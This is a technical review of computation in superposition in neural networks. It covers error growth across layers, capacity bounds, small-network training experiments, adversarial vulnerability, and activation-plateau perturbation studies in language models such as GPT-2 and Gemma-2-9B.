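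Without a safeguard, each circuit would pass its error to the others, and each layer would multiply the error by about √(Td/D), which is above 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the large network. The design avoids this growth by requiring that small noise not activate the neurons of inactive circuits. Their inputs stay at or below zero, so ReLU outputs exactly zero on any neuron that no active circuit uses. A circuit that lacks this property can gain it with two extra neurons. Errors can then pass only through the neurons of active circuits, which cannot be set to zero because they carry those circuits' own values.

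With this suppression, the error in inactive circuits stays near √(zd/D) at every depth. An active circuit keeps the error it already has and receives new propagation error at each layer from the second onward. If the new errors are independent, the error at layer ℓ is about

√((ℓ − 1) z T d²/D²)

This is the case g = 1 in the model of errors across layers, with fresh interference of size √(zTd²/D²). An earlier version of the design was based on an incorrect calculation of how errors propagate, and its errors grew too large over several layers.

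Take a network with D = 10,000 that runs T = 5,000 circuits of width d = 10, with z = 2 active at once. The circuits have 50,000 neurons per layer in total, five times as many as the large network. Up to constants, the formulas give these errors in an active circuit, relative to a signal of size 1:

| Layer | With suppression | Without suppression, starting from the same error at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
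| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 62 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 6 × 10¹⁵ |

Without suppression the error grows by a factor of about 2.2 per layer and exceeds the signal by layer 5. With suppression it grows slowly, but an error of 0.7 at layer 50 would still ruin most computations.

Depth can cancel the benefit of superposition here. The network could run 1,000 circuits without interference if each had its own ten neurons. Packing the same 1,000 circuits with the superposition design gives an error of about 0.31 at layer 50. If the error at that depth must be smaller, dedicated neurons are the better choice, unless the active circuits correct their own values, for example by rounding.

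The square-root growth also depends on how the circuits share neurons. The design moves each circuit to different neurons at every layer so the same circuits do not keep interfering with each other. If the errors had the same sign at every layer, they would add up to 4.9 by layer 50. Repeated interference is more likely in a residual stream, which this design lacks, because a feature can keep its direction there for many layers. The formula also assumes that the active circuits' own weights neither amplify nor shrink errors. If the weights amplified errors by 10 percent per layer, the errors would again grow exponentially.

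Some circuits can have a larger error than is typical. If a circuit shares a neuron with every active circuit, its overlap error is about z/S, so S should be much larger than z. But the requirement that two circuits share at most one neuron per block limits how large S can be. In the example, S can be at most 14, which makes the worst overlap error about 0.14.

With 14 copies of each neuron, a circuit uses at most 140 of the 10,000 neurons. A limit like this seems hard to avoid in an MLP, since any connection that lets a signal through also lets noise through. The two active circuits would together use less than 3 percent of the neurons, whereas about 20 percent of the MLP neurons in the language model GPT-2 are active at a time. GPT-2 could still use a similar mechanism, because a pair of neurons that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat below 0 and above 1, so it can suppress noise even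 while both neurons are active.

### Storing features and computing with them

These errors limit how many circuits the network can run. The propagation error at layer 2 reaches the size of the signal when T is about D²/(zd²), which is 500,000 in the example. Keeping the error small on every input reduces the limit by a further factor of z and a logarithm. The limit implies that the T circuits, which have Td² weights per layer in total, cannot have more weights than the large network, which has D² per layer.

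Storage alone allows far more. If the network only had to hold the circuits' values for a later readout, the number of circuits could be about

e^(D/(8zd)) / d

For the same D, d and z, this is on the order of 10²⁶. So storage capacity grows exponentially with width, while computational capacity grows quadratically.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that a similar limit applies to every design. They count the tasks that a network must be able to perform with suitable weights. Suppose the task is to rearrange m features into any required order. There are m! possible orders, and each needs a different setting of the weights, so describing the weights takes at least log₂(m!) bits. For a million features, this is about 18.5 million bits. If each weight holds 16 bits, the network needs about 1.2 million weights, or one square matrix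 about 1,075 neurons wide.

In general, computing m′ new features requires at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits of weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the network needs at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons, so a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Adler and Shavit prove the bound for rearrangements, for chosen sets of pairwise ANDs and for a broader class of similar tasks. It holds even if only two input features are present at a time and the network makes some mistakes. It also holds for any activation function, because the proof depends only on the number of possible weight settings.

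This limit doesn't apply to the universal AND because it is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to encode which task to perform. According to Shi and colleagues, the separation between storing and computing concerns a network that must be able to perform every task in a family. A language model is closer to this case, since training has to select which of a vast number of feature combinations matter.

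Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches their limit. When only a few features are present, it computes m′ chosen ANDs with about √m′ log m′ neurons in a fixed number of layers. It routes inputs that each affect few outputs into overlapping groups of neurons, with one group for each output. The results are exact, so a designer can chain any number of these blocks without accumulating error.

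The corresponding width for Hänni and colleagues is m′^(2/3), multiplied by an unspecified power of the logarithm. For a million outputs, the main term is 10,000 neurons, compared with 1,000 for the exact construction. But the logarithm is 14 to 20, depending on the base, so neither construction is clearly narrower at that size. The exact construction must also grow when more features are present. Allowing v of them multiplies its size by about v2^v log m, and for v = 10, v2^v alone is about 10,000.

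### Average accuracy and complete correctness

A layer that computes millions of features can have a tiny average error and still make a mistake on most inputs. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure this gap in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*. They store m features along random directions in D dimensions, with k present at once, and give every pair of features a gate that computes their AND. The gate adds the two readouts and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold, such as 3/2, and 0 otherwise. Each gate has its own output unit, so D counts only the dimensions of the stored vector.

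How wide that vector must be depends on what counts as success. With the threshold at 3/2 and the logarithm of k much smaller than that of m, the requirements are:

| Requirement | Width needed |
|---|---|
| The fraction of wrong outputs is close to zero | much larger than k |
| Every output is correct on a typical input | 8k ln m |
| The expected number of wrong outputs is close to zero | 16k ln m |
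| Every output is correct on every input | proportional to k² ln m |

Choosing the best threshold instead of 3/2 divides the two middle widths by four. The k² in the last row also appeared in Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's strict standard for reading features.

One simulation has 1,024 present features out of about 1.1 trillion and a width of 273,387. At least one output was wrong in 85 percent of 4,096 random draws of the directions and the present features, though the expected fraction of wrong outputs was only 7 × 10⁻²². Average accuracy looks perfect because nearly all of the 6 × 10²³ feature pairs contain no present feature, and the gates for those pairs almost never fail. With 50 percent more width, all outputs were correct in 99.8 percent of draws. If fifty such layers failed independently, all fifty would be correct about 89 percent of the time.

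The expected number of wrong outputs can also mislead in the opposite direction. In a simulation with an even larger set of features, every output was correct in all 4,096 draws, yet the exact calculation gave an expected 2.8 × 10¹⁹ wrong outputs. All the gates that use a feature share its readout, so one unusually large error in that readout can make an enormous number of them fail together. Draws with such errors are too rare to appear in the simulation, but they account for most of the expected number.

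For deep networks, Li and colleagues consider gates that read from a shared stream and write their outputs back to it along new random directions. Every gate outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a correct gate passes on no error from its inputs. Depth still matters because more layers contain more gates that could fail, and because the outputs of earlier layers accumulate in the stream. If Q is the total number of gates and K is the largest number of active features in the stream at any point, a width slightly greater than 16K ln Q is enough for AND gates with the threshold midway.

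Suppose each layer has a million gates and adds ten active features to a stream that starts with ten. A width of about 2,200 is enough for one layer, and about 142,000 is enough for fifty. Most of this increase comes from K, the number of active features, which grows from 10 to 500. The extra gates add little, since ln Q rises only from 13.8 to 17.7. If the network could erase old features exactly and keep only twenty active at a time, a width of about 5,700 would be enough for all fifty layers. These widths are sufficient and may not be necessary, but they grow with depth even when no error passes from one layer to the next.

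Li and colleagues relate this result to John von Neumann's 1956 work on building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Von Neumann used redundant copies of each signal and restored the correct value by majority vote. If each of three copies is independently wrong 1 percent of the time, and the voting itself adds no errors, the result is wrong only 0.03 percent of the time. Unlike von Neumann's parts, gates in superposition don't fail independently, because they read the same overlapping directions. Running the network again on the same input would reproduce the same interference. Extra copies help only if each is disturbed by different features, which is why the circuit design lets any two circuits share at most one neuron per block.

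## Controlled experiments on small networks

Experiments on small networks test whether these constructions work at practical sizes and whether training produces anything similar. Researchers know the correct value of every feature in these networks, so they can measure readout error exactly, which is rarely possible in a language model.

### A hand-built network of rotating vectors

In 2025 the designers of the many-circuits network tested it by setting the weights of one by hand. Each small circuit stores a vector with two entries and rotates it by a fixed, randomly chosen angle at every layer. A plain rotation passes on noise of any size, but the design requires inactive circuits to ignore small noise. Each circuit therefore also carries an "on" signal α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it is not. Each entry of the new vector is

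ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α

where r is the same entry of the rotated vector. The vector's length is at most 1, so when α = 1 the expression equals r. When α = 0 it equals 0.

The on signal also has to resist noise, so each layer passes it through a step:

ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)

The step is flat below 0.25 and above 0.75, so it removes errors smaller than 0.25. If a single ReLU such as ReLU(2α − 1) replaced it, an error in an active circuit's signal would double at every layer.

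The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and ran 557 circuits of four neurons each, 2.2 times as many as would fit if each circuit had its own neurons. Each circuit neuron had six copies. A rotation doesn't change the length of an error, so the active circuits' own weights had a gain of exactly 1.

The original design relied on the weights of different circuits being unrelated, but all these circuits handle the on signal in the same way, so their interference would have added up systematically. The design worked after the designers separated out the average weights and balanced them with small negative connections, which made the average interference between circuits zero.

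The error formula from the construction, adapted to these circuits, predicts that the mean squared error grows in proportion to depth. An error of 1 is no better than guessing the average vector. The table compares the formula's predictions with the measured results over five rotations:

| Active circuits | Predicted mean squared error after five rotations | Rotations for which the average circuit beat guessing | Rotations for which every circuit beat guessing |
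|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 3 | 0 |

With one active circuit, the squared error after the fifth rotation was at least thirty times the formula's prediction. The formula was accurate while errors were small, but it assumes that noise never switches on the neurons of inactive circuits, which stopped being true in deeper layers.

The step explains how the failure can start. An inactive circuit that shares a neuron with one active circuit picks up an error of 1/6, or about 0.17, in its on signal, which the step removes. Sharing neurons with two active circuits gives an error of 0.33, which exceeds the limit of 0.25. With two circuits active, this should happen to about ten of the 555 inactive ones in the first layer. Their neurons then switch partly on and disturb other circuits, which may switch on in turn. The designers call this runaway growth a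 "seizure". In their measurements, it began in the on signals of inactive circuits and later reached the active ones. The gain in this network thus depends on the size of the error, because the step removes errors in inactive circuits only if they are below the limit, and larger ones can spread.

The predictions held when T(d/D)² was below about 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, d their width and D the width of the large network. For 1,000 neurons and circuits of width four, that allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without superposition. If the limit stays the same at larger sizes, running ten times as many circuits as would fit without superposition takes 10,000 neurons per layer.

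One proposed fix is to store the "on" signals at the start and copy them from layer to layer without recomputing them, which a residual stream could do easily. The designers did not build this version because it works only if the same circuits stay active throughout, and in a real network the results of early layers probably determine which circuits are active later. Rounding layers like those of Hänni and colleagues could also protect the "on" signals, but they could protect the rotating vectors only if the designer limited those vectors to certain angles.

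Language models may avoid some of this difficulty. The designers suggest that many memorised facts need only shallow circuits, so errors have few layers in which to accumulate. Facts with the same answer, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France, could also share neurons without harm. The experiment doesn't test either conjecture.

### Whether training finds computation in superposition

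In 2025 Braun and colleagues introduced a small network that seemed to have learned computation in superposition. Its 50 neurons had to compute ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, few of which were active at a time. Without superposition, the obvious solution is to compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the rest. When an ignored input is active, with a value drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, its average squared error is 1/6, so the average over all 100 inputs is about 0.083, and the trained network's error was lower than that.

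Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the network's residual stream. The network placed its inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions and read the outputs back along the same directions. These directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so each output contained some interference before the neurons did anything. To produce the right output, the neurons had to supply

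ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M cancels the interference.

Bhagat and colleagues then trained the 50 neurons directly on this sum with different choices of M. When M was zero, the network no longer beat 0.083 on sparse inputs. When M was random, the loss fell as the typical entry of M grew to about 0.03, then rose. A network that had learned with M returned to the 0.083 solution when training continued without it, so M was not simply helping training find a better way to compute the 100 functions. Weights derived from M alone also beat 0.083 but did not match the trained network, so the explanation is incomplete.

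The network is therefore poor evidence that 50 neurons learned 100 functions, but it may be better evidence about error correction. The combined effect of its input and output weights closely resembled M, so the neurons were apparently cancelling part of the interference in the stream.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, which makes M zero, and replaced the usual mean squared error with the mean fourth power of the error. This loss penalises large errors much more heavily than small ones. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same sum of squares, but the fourth powers add up to 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Superposition replaces a few large errors with many small ones, so this loss favours it.

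With two of the 100 inputs active on average, training with the squared loss again produced a network that computed half the functions and ignored the others. Training with the fourth-power loss produced one that computed all 100 about equally well. On the fourth-power loss, the solution that computed only half the functions was about 28 times worse. The other powers tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly.

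In the new network, each input strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons and slightly inhibits the rest. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these sets, and two sets share about 0.6 neurons on average. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activation values onto another input's neurons, the second input's output was always the largest. The particular sets hardly matter, since a network with only three adjustable numbers and sets designed to overlap as little as possible came within 12 percent of the trained network's loss. The arrangement resembles the random sparse sets in Hänni and colleagues' constructions, but it arose through training.

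The network also makes its outputs smaller than the correct values, which reduces the interference that active inputs cause in the outputs for the many inactive ones. In a deep network, these shortfalls could multiply unless later layers corrected them. If each of ten layers passed on 90 percent of a feature's value, about 35 percent would remain.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) also found an effect of the loss in a larger set of experiments, reported in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*. They trained 400 small networks and calculated the least interference possible for any linear readout of their features. With the squared loss, the average squared interference was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum for that number of features and dimensions, as expected if the networks ignored some features. With the fourth-power loss, it was within 0.02 percent of the minimum. Random directions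 came within 0.05 percent, so a value near the minimum does not show that training produced a special arrangement.

Language models train on a third loss, based on the logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token. The experiments therefore show that the loss can determine whether superposition appears, but not what to expect in a language model.

These experiments also provide little evidence about depth, because the networks that learned to compute in superposition had one layer of neurons and clean inputs, so no error could propagate. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether superposition would still arise in deeper networks and whether anything like error-correcting layers would appear. No published experiment seems to have trained a small network to compute in superposition over several layers and measured how its errors grow. Such networks exist only as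 hand-made designs. One from 2025, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute to Gibson, has no error but allows only one active circuit at a time.

### How noise and depth change what networks learn

Adding noise to the inputs of a one-layer network is a simple way to imitate a deeper layer. One of the designers of the many-circuits network tried this in a preliminary experiment. Training confined each circuit to a small set of neurons when the inputs were noisy but not when they were clean, as the designers' theory predicts. However, the experiment used the squared loss, which sometimes put two circuits on the same neurons.

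Other results only partly fit this prediction. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network on the universal AND task and found dense circuits rather than the sparse ones in the constructions. But the fourth-power network used only about a tenth of its neurons for each input even though its inputs were clean, so sparse connections alone do not show that a network is filtering noise.

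Noise inside the network can also reduce the number of features it stores. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained networks of 16 to 128 hidden neurons with different amounts of dropout. They estimated the number of features by training a sparse autoencoder on the activations and calculating

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

where p_i is direction i's share of the total activation. If the autoencoder uses 100 directions equally, F is 100, and directions it rarely uses add little. Dropout reduced F by up to half, and accuracy fell as well. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature needs copies on several neurons to survive, which leaves room for fewer features. Interference is fixed for a given input, so it may not have the same effect.

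Depth changes what networks learn about modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by n, as on a clock with n hours. Networks solve this task with waves. To score a possible answer k to a + b, they approximately compute

Σ_f cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n)

where each f is a whole number called a frequency. Every term equals 1 at the correct answer. With n = 59 and only f = 1, the neighbouring answers score 0.994, so a small error could change the result. Other frequencies give those answers lower scores and widen the gap.

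McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained networks with one to four layers on addition modulo n. Plain networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number learned all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies, about 30 for n between 59 and 66. Adding a second hidden layer cut this to a number that grows only with the logarithm of n. In plain networks, the later layers used the same frequencies as the first, and replacing every neuron's input with a sum of waves at those frequencies preserved perfect accuracy.

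The number of frequencies may fall with depth because later layers repeat part of the computation and correct its errors, so the network needs fewer frequencies as backup. McCracken and colleagues did not test this explanation and say they do not know the cause. Learned input vectors also reduced the number in networks with one hidden layer, so the reduction does not require extra depth. Modular addition is also a weak test of interference because every frequency is active on every input, so no feature is rare. Bereska and colleagues found that networks that sort or reverse a sequence lost accuracy instead of using superposition when compressed into too few dimensions.

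### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that such changes work by slightly activating many features that overlap with a target feature, so that their interference adds up. They argue that the vulnerability compounds across layers because the wrongly activated features become the inputs to a similar attack at the next layer.

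As a rough estimate, suppose a layer stores 100 features along random unit vectors in 20 dimensions. If an attacker can adjust all the feature values by a fixed total amount, the worst adjustment changes one feature's readout by √(1 + 99/20), or about 2.4, times as much as it could without overlap. Ten such layers in a row could multiply the change several thousandfold, but only if the interference had the right signs at every layer and no layer suppressed it. The attacker would have to achieve this with one small change to the first layer's input, because that is all they control.

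Gorton and Lewis measured how superposition affects vulnerability to adversarial attacks in a network with one hidden layer. They trained 30 versions of the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, each storing 100 features in 20 dimensions, and varied how often the features were active. Versions with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attacks that changed the input by 10 percent of its length. Training the networks on attacks made them more robust and reduced the number of features they stored per dimension. This is good evidence that interference creates vulnerability at a single layer, but it can't show that the vulnerability grows with depth.

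Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a deeper network is less direct. They compared versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, that had received different amounts of adversarial training, and found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions better. They infer that those versions have less superposition. But reconstruction loss measures the autoencoder's error, which can change for reasons other than superposition.

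Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They used F to compare networks trained on several image datasets with attacks of different strengths. On tasks with two classes, adversarial training raised F to as much as double its original value. With ten classes, it lowered F by up to 60 percent. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. The two studies may be compatible, because Gorton and Lewis used classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Bereska and colleagues' pattern would also predict a reduction for a task that hard.

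In a ResNet-18 trained on simpler images, adversarial training reduced F by up to half in the early layers and raised it up to fourfold in the deep ones. This could happen if early interference does the most harm because it passes through more layers. Bereska and colleagues suggest another explanation, in which early layers respond to fine image details that small changes can exploit directly. Deciding between these explanations would require measuring how an adversarial change grows from layer to layer, which neither study did.

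## Perturbing the activations of trained language models

No one has a list of a large language model's true features, so researchers cannot measure its readout errors directly. Instead, they add errors to its activations and check whether later layers absorb small errors and let larger ones through, as the flat steps in the error-correcting constructions do.

### How the experiments work

The experimenter runs the model on a short text and, at an early layer, changes the residual stream of one token, usually the last. The remaining layers then run on the changed vector. The text and weights are the same as in an unperturbed run, so any difference between the two runs comes from the perturbation. Experimenters usually measure the distance between the two runs' activations at a late layer. Some instead use the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's next-token probabilities have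 changed.

Adding a vector to an activation changes both its length and its direction. To study direction alone, many experimenters rotate the activation:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · u

Here a is the original activation, ‖a‖ is its length, u is a unit vector perpendicular to a, and α is the angle of rotation. At 0 degrees the activation is unchanged, and at 90 degrees it has no component in its original direction.

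The experimenter repeats the run with larger and larger angles. If the late activations barely change at first and then change sharply, the original activation lies on an *activation plateau*, a region where small changes hardly affect later layers.

### The first evidence for plateaus

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) looked for plateaus in the 12-layer GPT-2 small because the theory of computation in superposition predicts them. They reasoned that a real activation contains about a hundred active features out of perhaps 20,000. A random perturbation changes nearly every feature's readout by a small amount, so error correction should remove most of these changes.

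They compared real activations with artificial ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. The model's predictions barely changed until a real activation was rotated by about 40 degrees, but they began to change as soon as an artificial one was rotated. Heimersheim cautioned that this might show only that GPT-2 behaves oddly on activations unlike those it normally produces.

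A second finding from the same report has held up less well. Moving a real activation toward another real activation changed the predictions sooner than moving it toward an artificial one. The difference between two real activations should consist of a limited number of features, so this seemed to show that the model is more sensitive to feature directions. But moving from activation a toward activation b, in the direction b − a, also removes a's own features. Forty percent of the way to b, every feature of a has lost 40 percent of its value.

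Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison using the difference between two other activations, without subtracting the original activation. The gap between real and artificial directions nearly vanished. It is unclear why subtracting the original activation favoured real targets in the first experiment, since both kinds of direction had subtracted it. Heimersheim then added a note to the 2024 report expressing less confidence in the sensitive-direction result. The evidence for the plateaus is stronger, since Lee and Heimersheim also observed them.

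If error correction causes the plateaus, any activation made of a few feature directions should have one. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, using activations built from SAE directions. In their most careful version, they replaced each active direction in a real activation with another, keeping its value. They chose the replacements to match how often the strongest direction is active and how much each of the others overlaps with it.

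They first perturbed real activations toward these synthetic ones. The late activations changed fastest at an average distance of about 22, compared with 21 for real targets and 26 for artificial ones. These directions also come from subtracting the original activation, so this result has the weakness that Lee and Heimersheim identified.

The other test started from the synthetic activations and perturbed them toward artificial ones. The plateaus around the synthetic activations were less pronounced than those around real activations and about as pronounced as those around artificial ones. The SAE's reconstruction error explained little of the difference. Either SAE directions are poor approximations of the model's features, or a plateau depends on which features occur together. In the second case, plateaus would offer little protection for unusual combinations of features, whose interference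 is also the least predictable.

### Boundaries between plateaus

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied what lies between plateaus. They took pairs of texts, moved the last token's activation after the first layer in a straight line from its value in one text to its value in the other, and measured how far the final activation moved. For the texts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the final activation hardly changed at first, jumped partway along and then hardly changed again. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate.

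Janiak and colleagues repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated texts in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from the Qwen2 and OLMo families. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training. Models with random weights showed almost straight lines, as the theory of random networks suggests, so training produces the plateaus.

They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, though they did not specify which version. The main evidence from 2026 comes from Gemma-2-9B, which has plateaus, so the exception may not apply to all Gemma models.

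The smooth change from "mist" to "dust" suggests that a plateau doesn't erase every small difference. If it did, the model could not make different predictions for similar texts. However, Janiak and colleagues divided each curve by the total change between the two texts, so we can't tell from a straight line how large that change was.

### Which parts of the network create plateaus

In 2025 two researchers traced plateaus through GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They used pairs of texts that differed only in the last token, and moved gradually from one text's activation to the other's at an early layer. At later layers they calculated

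d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

where x is the activation during the perturbed run, and A and B are its values for the two original texts. The ratio d is 0 at A and 1 at B.

The plateaus grew flatter and the boundary between them sharper with each layer. The same thing happened when the researchers kept measuring at the last layer but started the perturbation earlier. To separate the effect of the number of layers crossed from that of their position in the network, they also moved the starting and measuring layers together, a fixed distance apart. Plateaus appeared throughout the network, so no single layer is responsible for them, though early layers sharpened them more than late ones did.

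The researchers then froze one type of sublayer at a time by replacing its output with the average over all steps of the interpolation, so that it no longer responded to the perturbation. Freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely, while freezing the attention outputs had little effect. Attention could in principle have produced plateaus, because its weights level off near 0 and 1 when one score is much smaller or larger than the others.

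Normalization was another possible cause of the plateaus. Repeating the experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm produced almost identical curves. Other researchers had made this version by replacing LayerNorm with a linear operation and fine-tuning the model to restore its performance. Plateaus can therefore exist without normalization, but this model was originally trained with LayerNorm, and one trained without it from the start might behave differently.

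These tests cover only one model and focus on a pair of texts that showed a clear plateau, although other pairs gave nearly straight lines. The results fit the mathematical constructions well, because the constructions also place error correction in the MLP layers and spread it over the depth of the network.

### How repeated flattening works

A weak flattening effect can become strong when many layers repeat it. As an illustration, let t be an activation's position on the line from A (t = 0) to B (t = 1), and suppose each layer moves it to

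t − 0.1 · t(1 − t)(1 − 2t)

Near either end, a layer multiplies a small error by 0.9. Near the midpoint, it multiplies small differences by 1.05. The table shows two pairs of activations that both start 0.1 apart:

| Starting positions | Positions after 30 layers | Difference after 30 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 0 and 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.40 |

The error near A has almost disappeared, while the difference across the midpoint has grown fourfold. The per-layer gain g in such a network depends on where the activation lies.

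For interference, this would make typical errors harmless and rare ones worse. A typical error leaves the activation close to its correct position, and later layers pull it back. But if many interfering features happen to push in the same direction, they can carry the activation past the midpoint, and later layers then pull it toward the wrong answer. By the last layer, the activation could look just like that of a different text.

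In *Chaos in reason*, a perturbation's size in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to its initial size. Such proportionality among very small perturbations doesn't rule out a plateau, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range. In the illustration, errors of 0.001 and 0.002 near A both shrink by about 10 percent per layer, so their ratio stays close to two.

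### Testing whether layers favour feature directions

A network that ignored all small changes, including changes in its features, would also have plateaus, so plateaus alone do not show that a network corrects interference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore tested whether a perturbation along one feature direction breaks the plateau more easily than an equally large perturbation split between two feature directions.

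Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B. They rotated the residual stream at layer 2 and measured the distance between the perturbed and unperturbed activations at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts. The *plateau-breaking angle* is the smallest rotation at which this distance exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum response along the less responsive one, so that both directions reached it.

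They didn't know the model's true features, so they used three kinds of candidates:

- *Contrastive directions* are average differences between matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The 33 directions covered 14 concepts such as gender, wealth and verb tense, as well as 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages.
- *SAE directions* came from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. The test used the 33 that were most active on a sample of web text.
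- *MELBO directions* came from a search for the perturbations that most change a later layer. The search uses no labels, but the directions it finds often change the model's behaviour in ways that people can interpret.

The controls were random directions, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and averaged differences between randomly paired texts. The last control is the most demanding because it differs from a contrastive direction only in that the pairs share no concept.

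### The exponent p

To test a pair of directions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first made them perpendicular to each other and to the original activation. They then rotated toward mixtures

u(φ) = cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂

where φ runs from 0 degrees, which gives u₁ alone, to 90 degrees, which gives u₂ alone. If α(φ) is the plateau-breaking angle for a mixture, and α₁ and α₂ are the angles for the two pure directions, the results should fit

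(sin α(φ) cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α(φ) sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

This curve is called a superellipse. Each term in brackets is the rotation along one direction, as a fraction of the rotation needed to break the plateau along that direction alone. With p = 2 the curve is a circle, so a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction. As p increases, the curve bulges toward a square. In a perfect square, the plateau would break only when the rotation along one of the two directions reached that direction's own threshold.

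For two equally sensitive directions, the sine of the rotation needed to break the plateau is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times larger for an equal mixture than for either direction alone. If each direction alone breaks the plateau at 20 degrees, the mixture breaks it at 20 degrees when p = 2, 22.6 degrees when p = 3, and 28.9 degrees as p goes to infinity and the plateau's shape approaches a perfect square.

The results for Gemma-2-9B were:

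| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra rotation an equal mixture needs at the mean p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Differences between random pairs | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

All three kinds of candidates had higher averages than the controls. The evidence is strongest for contrastive directions and weakest for MELBO directions, whose interval overlaps those of the controls. The effect is also modest. Splitting a perturbation equally between two contrastive directions makes the plateau about 6 percent harder to break.

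However, the result for contrastive directions is robust. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replicated it in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. They also varied the layers, the threshold, the source of the texts and the measure of change, and replaced the rotation with addition. The mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 in every case. When they gradually turned the contrastive directions toward random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

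The formula divides each direction by its own plateau-breaking angle, so a high p does not mean that a direction is especially sensitive. Earlier experiments on three of the six models found that contrastive directions broke the plateau at much smaller rotations than random ones, while SAE directions generally behaved like random ones. An SAE direction can therefore need a large rotation to break the plateau and still break it more easily than a mixture does.

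### Why p = 2 cannot favour more directions than dimensions

The formula comes from a model in which the response to a perturbation v is

R = F(Σ w_i |f_i·v|^p)

where the f_i are feature directions, the w_i are their weights and F is an increasing function. With p = 2, the sum is a quadratic form, vᵀAv, where A is a D-by-D matrix and D is the number of dimensions. Such a matrix has only D eigenvalues, which give the response along D perpendicular directions and determine it along every other.

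Features cannot all produce a larger response than every mixture. If the eigenvalues are all equal, the response is the same in every direction. If they differ, some mixtures of the most responsive directions produce a larger response than the least responsive features.

Suppose a network stores ten times as many features as it has dimensions, along random unit directions with equal weights. With p = 2, the sum is about 10 for a typical random perturbation of length 1 and about 11 for a perturbation along a feature. But some mixtures reach about 17 because they overlap slightly with unusually many features, so the layer would respond more strongly to them than to any real feature.

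Higher powers reduce the contribution of small overlaps. An overlap of 1/64 contributes about 1/4,096 when squared, but only about 1 part in 17 million when raised to the fourth power. With D = 4,096 and p = 4, the same 40,960 features therefore give a sum of about 0.007 for a typical random perturbation, compared with about 1 for a perturbation along a feature.

A network in superposition therefore needs a value above 2 to favour all its features. But a value above 2 doesn't show that the network uses superposition, because a network with 33 perpendicular features, each with its own threshold, would also produce one. The experiment used only 33 contrastive directions, far fewer than the model has dimensions, and discarded pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.1 or more.

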